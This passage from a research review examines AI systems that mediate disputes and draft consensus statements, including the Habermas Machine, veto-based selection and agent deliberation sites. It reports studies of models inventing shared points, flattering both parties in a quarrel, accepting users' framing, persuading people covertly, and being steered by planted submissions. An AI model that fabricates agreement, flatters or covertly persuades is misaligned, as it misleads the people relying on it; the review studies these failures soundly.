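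Li and colleagues counted how often people admitted gaps in their knowledge. About 42% of those who wrote alone did, compared with 22% of those who used the chatbot, probably because the writing task asked everyone about such gaps, while the chatbot decided when to raise them. The researchers don't report how many assumptions people stated, or how many of those their opponents shared. The transcripts would be a good place to start looking, but for a complete list, the chatbot should ask every participant about their assumptions.

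Talking to a chatbot also doesn't always work better than writing an essay. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot that took the opposite side or in an essay. Overall, the chatbot did no better than the essay at narrowing the gap between how people felt about allies and opponents. People who argued for their own view reported more understanding of the other side's perspective after talking to the chatbot than after writing an essay. But for people who argued *against* their own view, the essay worked better (*d* = 0.53), perhaps because the chatbot kept giving them arguments for what they already believed. Only 58 people wrote essays, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that someone trying to work out an opponent's premises might do better alone.

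### Rewording what people say

Earlier research tried to improve conversations by changing how people expressed themselves. In October 2022, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired 1,574 people for online chats with someone who disagreed with them about gun control. In some pairs, GPT-3 intercepted some of one person's messages and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The sender could pick one, edit it or keep the original. Senders accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

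The benefits went mainly to the partners of people who received at least one suggestion. These partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on a measure that included feeling heard and understood, and they were about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views in general. This second effect rose to roughly 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions, but fewer than half the participants were in conversations that long. The suggestions didn't change views on gun control any more than ordinary conversation did, and the researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted people again nearly three months later.

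The suggestions were designed to change a message's tone and keep its content, so a premise hidden in the original would usually stay hidden. Feeling understood is also weak evidence here that the sender understood, because GPT-3 wrote the restatement and the sender may only have clicked on it.

*Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of prompts encouraging people to acknowledge the limits of what they know. The trial suggests that such prompts can make political posts humbler without making people post less. Humbler people might be more willing to question an assumption, but they would first have to notice it.

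### Facilitating a group

A model can also join the discussion as a facilitator, which can help when the question has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to pick the correct candidate. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups succeeded, compared with 26 of 46 with either of two kinds of AI facilitator.

The results are less encouraging for questions without a checkable answer, which include most polarized disputes. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real money among charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though agreement was already high without them. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but turns were no more evenly spread among members than without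 one.

One version of the facilitator most often stepped in when people gave no justification or agreed too soon, and some participants said its questions made them think more deeply. This seems promising for finding hidden premises, but the researchers measured agreement about money.

The facilitators also shifted the average share for one charity by as much as 5.5 percentage points. Judging from the transcripts, they seem to have done this partly by repeating people's proposals, which gave unusual ones more weight. Restating a person's answer gives them a chance to correct it, but doing so in front of a group may also lead others to support it. For example, if a facilitator neatly summarizes one parent's assumption about bullying, the other parents may adopt it.

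Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), in *From Divergence to Consensus*, used a model as a facilitator that changed its approach as the discussion went on. Thirty Greek students met in pairs for 75 sessions, and the model proposed a position that both might accept. If either student rejected it, the model asked why and then chose one of five strategies: clarify a misunderstanding, summarize the discussion, point out common ground, suggest a compromise, or reframe the question.

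The researchers compared three models by how similar the accepted proposal was to each student's original opinion. ChatGPT 4.0 scored 0.70, AI21's Jamba 0.61 and Mistral Large 2 0.58. Every pair had a facilitator, so the study can't show whether any of the models helped. Similar wording is also weak evidence of agreement.

Reframing is the most interesting of the five strategies for finding a shared premise. One question the students discussed was whether education should prioritize digital technology or basic literacy and numeracy. Two people could argue about this while both assuming that more of one must mean less of the other. A facilitator could ask them whether that is true. But the instruction was to make the question "more agreeable or clearer", and a model can do that by removing the "or". The students would then agree without noticing what they had both assumed.

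## AI that drafts statements both camps can endorse

An AI mediator can also skip the conversation and draft a group statement, a text meant to express what the members of a group can jointly endorse. If supporters and opponents of school uniforms both endorse one, it might state a premise they already shared, or it might only be wording that neither side dislikes enough to reject. We can't tell which from the endorsement alone, so we also have to look at how the system wrote the statement and what else people reported about it.

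### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind, the Habermas Machine. The team built it at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It dates from 2023 and 2024 and runs on Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old.

The machine works like a mediator who meets each party privately. Group members never spoke to one another. In most of the experiments, groups of about five people spent an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first spent five minutes writing an opinion, which averaged 65 words and usually included a reason.

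The researchers further trained one copy of Chinchilla on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. This copy took all the opinions as input and generated many candidate statements. The researchers trained a second copy, the reward model, on earlier participants' rankings. Given one person's opinion, it predicted how that person would rank the candidates.

The system then used these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of candidates by counting how many voters prefer each one. A candidate that beats all the others wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of victories from one candidate to another, rating each chain by its weakest victory. The researchers chose this method because nearly identical candidates don't split the vote.

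The group members ranked the statements that had won several simulated elections, and their rankings were combined with the Schulze method to pick a winner. Each person then wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The machine used the members' opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

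### What the experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all adults living in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

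That is a modest advantage over nonprofessional mediators, and this test left out the critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's biggest advantage may be speed, since it took seconds to do what took the human mediators several minutes.

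Across three sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put work into the critiques, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that never saw them. People ranked these statements lower than the ones that used the critiques.

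Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of an issue from the percentage on the larger side, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 and one that splits three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

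In 75 other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and division didn't change. This suggests that mediation reduces division more than exposure to other views does. But people in these groups rated five paragraphs without discussing them, so the experiment doesn't compare the machine with people talking. Convergence was similar when the human mediator's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is a human or a machine.

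This measure of division can't detect a shared hidden premise. If the two parents discovered that they both judge uniforms only by their effect on bullying, they could still disagree about uniforms and their score wouldn't improve. (The Deliberative Reason Index, by contrast, compares agreement about reasons with agreement about conclusions.)

The surveys after each question are more informative. People said 30.1% of the time that their view had moved closer to the group's, and 60.3% of the time that it hadn't changed. Yet 66.6% of the time they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. If both questions cover the same rounds, then in at least 26.9% of cases someone reported no change of view and still preferred the group's text to their own.

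Those cases are the best evidence here that a group statement can reveal something people already thought. But people may only have recognized a better-written version of their own position, since a paragraph written in five minutes is easy to improve. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have picked out a premise from each statement and asked people about it before showing them the statement.

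Another analysis suggests that most of the statements were compromises between positions. The researchers used an embedding model to place the opinions and statements on a line from agreement to disagreement. About 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the group's own opinions. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% after the critiques. So the statements reflected dissenting views, but the line measures only stance, and two statements with very different reasons could fall at the same point on it.

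### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public to discuss a policy. In April and May 2023, the researchers held an online version with 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. It met for three one-hour sessions and, unlike a standard assembly, had no expert witnesses.

Endorsement was about as high as before, and division fell again. All the groups considered the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. The other two questions were about a higher minimum wage and reaching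 net zero emissions. Views on Brexit didn't move.

If people in separate groups arrive at the same view, they might be working out what follows from values they share, or they might be responding to a slant in the machine's statements. Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation and found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards a policy and how many members moved towards it. The estimated link was positive, though, so the test doesn't rule out a small effect.

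### How a majority can choose a statement that others reject

Suppose five parents use a similar system to decide how many days a week children should wear a uniform. It offers them six statements, one for each number of days from zero to five. Three parents want as many uniform days as possible, and the other two want as few as possible.

The Schulze method picks five days because three of the five parents prefer it to every alternative, even though the other two rank it last of the six options. A majority vote is a defensible way to make a decision, but it is odd to call the result the group's common ground.

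*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Habermas Machine's voting rule does not guarantee the minority influence over the statements in any particular group, even though the minority had influence on average. The paper instead proposes the proportional veto core, a criterion Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Under this criterion, every coalition has a power to block statements that grows with its size.

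A coalition with a fraction *t* of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a share of more than 1 − *t* of the other statements to it. Two of the five parents can therefore block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the candidates to it, and three can if they all prefer more than 40%.

The two parents against uniforms can block "five days" because they prefer five of the six candidates (83%) to it, and "four days" because they prefer four of the six (67%) to it. The three in favour can block "two days" because they prefer half the candidates to it, and "one day" and "no days" because they prefer even more candidates to those. That leaves "three days" as the only candidate that no group can block.

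The parents could reach this result by taking turns to strike out the remaining statement they liked least. Whatever the order of turns, those in favour would strike out zero, one and two days, and those against would strike out five and four.

Two parents could never block the winner of such a procedure. Each parent struck out a statement while the eventual winner was still available, so each must have preferred the winner to the statement they struck out. Excluding those two statements and the winner itself, there are at most three of the six that both parents could prefer to the winner, and they would need four to block it.

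"Three days" protects both sides, but like the half-open window that Follett avoided in the library, it is a compromise that doesn't show why anyone wants uniforms. Vetoes may also favour bland statements. Hardly anybody would strike out "children should feel safe at school", but agreeing on it would settle nothing.

### What the veto method guarantees

A language model can write an endless supply of statements, so we can't count them as we did for the parents. Chooi and colleagues instead measure the size of a set of statements by the probability, *μ*, that the model's next statement belongs to it. They also allow a margin of error, *ε*. A coalition *T*, out of *n* people, can block a statement if its members all prefer some set *S* to it and

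*μ*(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + *ε*.

A statement's critical *ε* is the smallest *ε* at which no coalition can block it, and a lower value means better common ground. If the six statements about uniforms are equally likely, "three days" has a critical *ε* of 0. For "five days" it is 5/6 + 2/5 − 1, or about 0.23.

The proposed method draws a set of statements from the model. It then repeatedly picks a person at random and removes that person's least favourite of the remaining statements, until one is left. With enough draws, the last statement will very probably have a critical *ε* below the designer's chosen margin. The number of draws needed grows roughly with 1/*ε*² and doesn't depend on population size. In the worst case, no method can do much better.

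For a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the guarantee requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many vetoes. Nobody can pick the worst of 10,800 statements, and comparing them two at a time would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the vetoes, and the guarantee would then depend on its predictions. About 30 draws would be enough for a 95% chance of *including* a suitable statement, but the additional draws and the vetoes are needed to identify it.

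The guarantee also depends on which statements the model tends to write. If four of the six candidates had been slightly different versions of "five days", the same vetoes would have left one of those four. Exact duplicates don't affect the Schulze method, but this can leave a minority unprotected. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under Schulze, whereas the minority can block it under the veto criterion.

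The researchers tested the voting rules on simulated people. GPT-5 mini played 100 voters with detailed personas, wrote a statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each rule picked a statement based on only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated the critical *ε* of that statement for the full 100.

On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.011, and choosing at random 0.061. Plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first places wins, did worse than random, at 0.087. On each of the other five topics, the Schulze method averaged 0.004 or less. The Schulze averages are all far below the 0.23 in the parents' example, so the lopsided results that the method permits seem to have been rare here. The simulated voters may have been more uniform than real ones, but the rules ranked in the same order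 on datasets of real people's preferences.

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement. This worked well for mixed groups, averaging 0.003 on abortion when the model had the 20 statements and everyone's rankings. When all the voters were conservatives, the average rose to 0.198, slightly worse than choosing at random, while the veto rule stayed at 0.001. Chooi and colleagues had expected trouble with one-sided groups, because developers train models to suit the general population. Such a model could also include a premise in a group's statement because most people accept it, even if the group doesn't.

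### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to using AI to generate consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks an automatic consensus generator raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit rationality.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas as claiming that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Palomo Hernández reads Habermas as requiring only that people be open to agreement when they argue, since otherwise they are just trying to impose a position. On this reading, a discussion can properly end without agreement, and Habermas even called consensus "unattainable". He cares instead that people test one another's claims and keep any conclusion open to challenge.

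By this standard, the Habermas Machine leaves out the most important part of deliberation, which is having to answer other people's arguments. Participants write opinions and rank statements alone. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. Participants also write critiques, but these only partly solve the problem because people address them to the machine rather than to each other.

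Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the design excludes a process that ends without explicit agreement. Even in the set of groups where unanimity rose to 38.6%, most were still divided at the end. But the machine gave those groups a winning statement too, and a reader who saw only the statement might not realize they were divided.

Another criticism concerns how the questions were chosen. The researchers had a language model generate questions that might divide people, then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández points out that this leaves no way to identify an existing consensus as something worth debating, which is what we should look for under Ramsey's maxim. A system that maximizes endorsement would count the hidden premise shared by the hard determinist and the libertarian as a success, as double crux would.

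### Statements that record disagreement

Some of the machine's designers responded to the general objection in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, January 2026). They say a group statement can either express a single shared view or take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion.

This form suits the uniforms dispute well. A statement could read, "We agree that schools should require uniforms if and only if they reduce bullying, but we disagree about whether they do." The first half states the shared hidden premise and the second half states the double crux. Both parents could endorse it without changing their positions on uniforms, and it would be far more useful to them than "three days".

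It is less clear what such an endorsement means. The 2026 paper takes its idea of common ground from linguistics, where the term means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues suggested that some people might endorse a statement because it fairly reports a "settled disagreement". A parent could therefore endorse the whole sentence about bullying as a decent summary of the meeting while privately thinking that cost matters too. To find out whether each parent believes the first half, someone would have to ask about it separately.

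The designers also don't test whether the machine produces good statements of this kind. They acknowledge that maximizing endorsement in a large group might lead to short, bland statements, and suggest working in stages to prevent this. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But a premise that one person at each table rejects might look unanimous by the end, unless the statements record dissent. The designers also note that the machine depends on people reporting their opinions sincerely, which is a lot to assume when real political decisions are at stake.

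In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes that every candidate statement include a line naming the value conflicts that remain. To trace each clause to its sources, the system would remove a person's contribution, rewrite the clause and check what changed. If a premise stayed in the statement after the system had removed every contribution that expressed it, the model probably supplied it. This would directly test where a premise came from, but so far it is only a design.

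Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedure that represents it, so an AI-drafted statement may not reveal what a group already thought. They recommend using such statements to guide further discussion and warn against treating them as binding decisions. Their argument is persuasive for a question like "what does the town want?", since different fair voting rules can give different answers. It matters less for a shared premise, because whether a particular parent accepts that only bullying counts is a fact about that parent, which we can check by asking them.

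### Letting people write the candidates

Some platforms already in public use look for common ground among texts people wrote. On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. A program groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with high approval in every group. X's Community Notes uses a similar rule to choose which notes to attach to posts. Chooi and colleagues cite research showing that this approach reduces engagement with misinformation.

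They object that these rules protect only the groups the program has identified, while the veto criterion protects every possible coalition. That limitation hardly matters in a dispute between two known camps, though. High approval in both camps is close to the acceptance condition for a shared hidden premise, closer than anything the Habermas Machine measures. People are unlikely to submit the premises they leave unstated, but a model could infer candidates from both camps' arguments and add them to the list for a vote.

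### Agents that deliberate for their users

On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents deliberate for users, who don't have to write or vote themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews each user, keeps notes on the user's views and joins deliberations while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion from its notes, ranks the group statements that other agents have proposed and can propose one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction. In May 2026, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

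The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, two opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745 when the agents worked from their notes alone. The average was 0.649 when the agents had first interviewed their users about the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar (0.747).

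Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default views are showing up in place of the users' own. If so, a premise could appear in dozens of opinions and in the winning statement even if no user held it.

They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using the agents' opinions from ten deliberations. Language models judged how well each statement represented each agent's user and how easily a policymaker could act on it. They rated the site's own method the most representative, but its statements were vague, and the two judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for actionability. A single model told to read all the opinions and be specific produced statements that scored 3.9 and 2.9.

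According to the paper, a statement has to give up some representativeness to become more specific. That makes sense, since naming a deadline or a budget gives people something to object to. How much it has to give up is much less certain, because the judges disagreed when comparing the statements with a baseline text. The GPT judge preferred the specific statement to the baseline only 26% of the time, but preferred the site's own statement 62% of the time. For the Claude judge, the figures were 87% and 93%, so being specific made little difference to its ratings.

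Habermolt users can correct their agents at any time, and the site emails them weekly about an action that may have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When a user corrects the agent's notes, its earlier opinions in other deliberations don't change. A winning statement is therefore a prediction about what users would endorse, and most of them have never confirmed it.

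## How models produce false common ground

False common ground is agreement that a mediator reports or induces but that the parties don't have, or that disappears once someone makes its wording precise. It differs from an agreement trap, in which two models do agree, but on a wrong answer.

### Inventing agreement

Asking a model which hidden premise two arguments share assumes that they share one. Models tend to supply what they are asked for, much as DeepSeek wrote a chain of premises towards whichever conclusion Feng and Hunter's prompt called for. A good test for this is to give the model two arguments that share no hidden premise.

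In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of news articles or conversations and asked them to summarize what the documents said about a topic that none of the documents discussed. They told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing fitted. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 did best but still wrote one in roughly 29% of cases. The models also abstained less often when they had more documents to read, so a model given a hundred arguments from each camp may be more likely to invent a shared premise.

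In another test, the topic was real, but the models had to report only points that the documents shared. They responded to the instruction by writing shorter summaries, but the proportion of points that matched nothing on the reference list rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Not all of these errors were fabrications, because a true detail found in only one article also counted. In a dispute, that mistake matters just as much as fabrication, because it would attribute one side's premise to both.

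These are 2024 models, and current ones would probably abstain more often, though nobody seems to have published the same test on them. But the test was easier than ours because the documents didn't contradict one another. The points were also stated in the text, so a reader could check them there, which isn't possible with a hidden premise.

Models also produce too much agreement when they play the parties. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used language models to replay the discussions of 100 human groups on the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each model started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. The simulated groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode.

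Part of the problem is that about a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the models almost always did. But the gaps were nearly the same in a subset of 45 groups where Shao matched participation. Consensus among the models also didn't indicate whether they had the right answer. So if two simulated parents agree on a premise about school uniforms after talking for a while, that is weak evidence that real parents would.

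### Wording that each camp reads differently

Suppose a mediator offers the two parents the sentence "Any uniform policy should respect families' circumstances." Both would probably endorse it. The parent who favours uniforms takes it to mean that the school should help poorer families buy them, while the parent who opposes them takes it to mean that a family can opt out.

The parents agreed on a sentence, but there was no premise they both accepted. Their agreement ends when the sentence is made precise. If it becomes "Every child must wear the uniform, and the school will pay for families who can't afford it", the parent who opposes the uniform rejects it. If it becomes "A family that objects to the uniform doesn't have to buy it", the parent who supports the uniform rejects it.

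A famous diplomatic example is Resolution 242, which the United Nations Security Council adopted unanimously after the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. It calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has read this to mean some of the territories, and Arab states have read it to mean all of them. Adding "some" or "all" would probably have prevented a unanimous vote.

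A system that selects statements for wide endorsement will tend to favour vague wording, because it gives people less to object to. The statements that scored best for representing Habermolt's users were also vague, but nobody asked those users what they took the statements to mean. No one seems to have measured how often people who endorse an AI mediator's statement disagree once it is made precise. The closest example is Sabien's story about the CIA analysts who agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" but meant different things by it, and it didn't involve a language model.

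### Leaving people out

A summary can also make people seem to agree by leaving out those who don't. One Canadian case is unusually well documented. In October 2025, the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) held a 30-day public consultation on a new AI strategy. It used four language models to find common themes in about 64,600 responses to 26 questions, and people reviewed the results. The government also used AI to summarize 32 papers from a panel of experts. It published those papers, so anyone can compare them with the summary.

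*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares the experts' views with the government's summary of them. Nearly all the experts thought that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. According to Geist, this disagreement largely disappears from the summary, which presents trust as a settled objective. The experts did share the premise that trust matters, but the summary wrongly presented this as agreement about how to gain it.

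Geist based the comparison partly on ChatGPT and Perplexity summaries of the same papers, and those summaries may have had gaps of their own. It is also hard to tell how much of the smoothing came from the models, because officials were writing what Geist calls "government-speak" long before they used language models.

BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* counted keywords in the public's responses and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of them and about harms in 34.6%. The official report acknowledged that people were divided between optimism and scepticism but gave no numbers, so a reader couldn't tell whether the split was even or lopsided. Keyword counts are crude, since a response saying that AI poses no threat to privacy still contains the word "privacy". A lawyer BetaKit interviewed wasn't surprised by the report's lack of detail, saying such reports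 are only supposed to give a flavour of the discussion.

Some objections never reached the models. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, describes a group of critics who thought the survey was biased towards particular outcomes and announced they would boycott it. The official summary doesn't mention the controversy.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) ran a controlled test of 18 models as summarizers. The researchers collected 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each participant whether they thought most people in the country would disagree with them. A separate model, trained on people's ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

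People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. With a randomly chosen "minority", the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall score. Some gap is reasonable, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will cover rare views less. The scoring model also agreed only moderately with people (a correlation of about 0.48).

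The researchers also used a program to find opinions that were unusual in content, including unusual reasons for a common stance. For example, one person supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and most came from people who didn't think they were in the minority. Such omissions are a particular problem for finding shared premises, because if a summary of each camp leaves out members with unusual reasons, each camp will seem to argue from a single premise, and the summaries will be much easier to match than the real camps.

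Models may be especially likely to leave out views that rest on personal experience. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments people had submitted. About 60% of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% came from experience, a smaller share than in the human comments. Among the human comments, labour unions wrote about safety, industry wrote mostly about costs, and no single group raised every concern. *DOCKET* argues that a summarizer with the same tendency would tell an agency only what the median lawyer would have said. That is plausible, but the models in the experiment wrote comments rather than summarizing them, and a model given the real comments might do better.

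Using several models could help detect false common ground. *When Models Disagree* (2026) applied more than one model to 1,260 public comments about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits, and treated disagreement between the models as a way to audit their interpretations. Comparing models should catch an objection that one reports and another drops, but it won't catch an objection that they all drop.

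Models don't always omit minority views. Tessler and colleagues found that, on average, the Habermas Machine's statements didn't underweight the minority. But the machine combined about five opinions rather than a thousand, and the people whose views it might have dropped could object before the final version.

### Flattering both sides

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to praise or agree with its user more than it should. A sycophantic model that mediates between two parents and meets them separately might tell each that the other basically sees things their way. Nobody seems to have measured exactly that, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) measures how often a model takes both sides of the same quarrel, which is similar.

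The study used 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and paired each with a version told by the other party. In one, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. The mother describes the evening as "a much-needed night with my coworkers". The table shows how often each model told both parties that they weren't at fault, in the consumer app and through the developer API.

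| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

The differences between the columns are large, and the study can't show what causes them. Apps usually add their own instructions, perhaps to make the model friendlier, but that wouldn't explain why DeepSeek's results differed in the opposite direction. Someone who tests a mediator through one route and releases it through the other may get quite different behaviour.

 

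Some of the double verdicts probably come from differences between the stories rather than from flattery, since a "much-needed night" is different evidence from a trip to a sports bar. Real mediation has the same difficulty, because each parent describes the dispute in their own terms. Giving the model both accounts at once should help, though the study didn't try it.

A second form of sycophancy, accepting the assumptions built into a question, matters more for finding hidden premises. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Social Sycophancy*. In one example, a person asked how to become more fearless after a couple of bad falls on a longboard and nearly being hit by a car. GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, whereas a human suggested that fear was a good ally. Across eight models, now old, 90% of replies accepted the asker's framing, compared with 60% of human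 replies. A model with this habit will be poor at following Ramsey's maxim. If both parents ask for help on the assumption that only bullying matters, the model will probably help each of them argue from that assumption.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference datasets developers use to train models reward sycophantic answers. The style of the prompt also matters. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reported a sycophantic agreement rate of 93% with a casually worded prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% with one framed for an expert. An analyst can easily write neutral prompts, but people in a dispute are likely to write casual ones.

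A mediator that flatters each side in private can also make the joint meeting harder. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. On the rating scales, those who got a sycophantic version were afterward about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Two parents who had each spoken with a flattering mediator could arrive at the joint meeting expecting the other to apologize.

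### Talking people into it

Sometimes people come to hold a premise because the mediator proposed it. They may really agree by the end, but the report that they had shared the premise all along is false.

Chatbots that argue for a position can change people's political views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Arguments packed with information worked best, but the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). Scientific American reports experiments in which a chatbot arguing for a candidate moved American voters' preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. Many were still persuaded a month later. The effects were larger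 in Canada and Poland.

These chatbots were instructed to persuade people, who gave them their full attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 people use a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

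The eight-week stealthy version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, that is a change of about 1 percentage point compared with 21. The stealthy version had few chances to argue, because about 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics.

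That is reassuring about everyday chatbots but not about mediators, because people come to mediation specifically to discuss their dispute. Another experiment in the same study is closer to mediation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a balanced view and others a more positive one. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. A mediator not told to favour one side would presumably shift attitudes less, but it might still favour one by default.

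People may also be less guarded with a machine. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research in which people saw AI systems as more objective and neutral than humans, even when the systems reproduced biases in their training data. If one parent proposed that only bullying should count, the other would look for problems with the idea, but might accept the same proposal from a chatbot without examining it. That is helpful if the premise is good and harmful if it isn't.

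Anyone who controls an AI mediator's instructions or the submissions it reads can also steer it deliberately. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) shows in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that submissions can redirect an AI-written consensus statement.

### What it costs

Dissenters are the most likely to lose out when a statement reports that the group agrees, because they then have to challenge the statement as well as the majority. Having an AI relay their objections doesn't necessarily help. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. In some groups, an AI relayed the junior's messages. Participation rose, but the juniors felt less safe speaking up and less satisfied, because the seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. Across all the groups, with or without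 AI, 80% of decisions went the way the seniors wanted.

False agreements can also fail later. The parents who endorsed "respect families' circumstances" will discover their disagreement when the school sends out the order forms, and by then each may think the other has broken a promise. They will also have good reason to distrust the next consensus. No study seems to have followed AI-mediated agreements long enough to count such failures, but participants in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study of what makes people accept a decision that went against them, warned that hiding how a group reached its decision invites suspicion.

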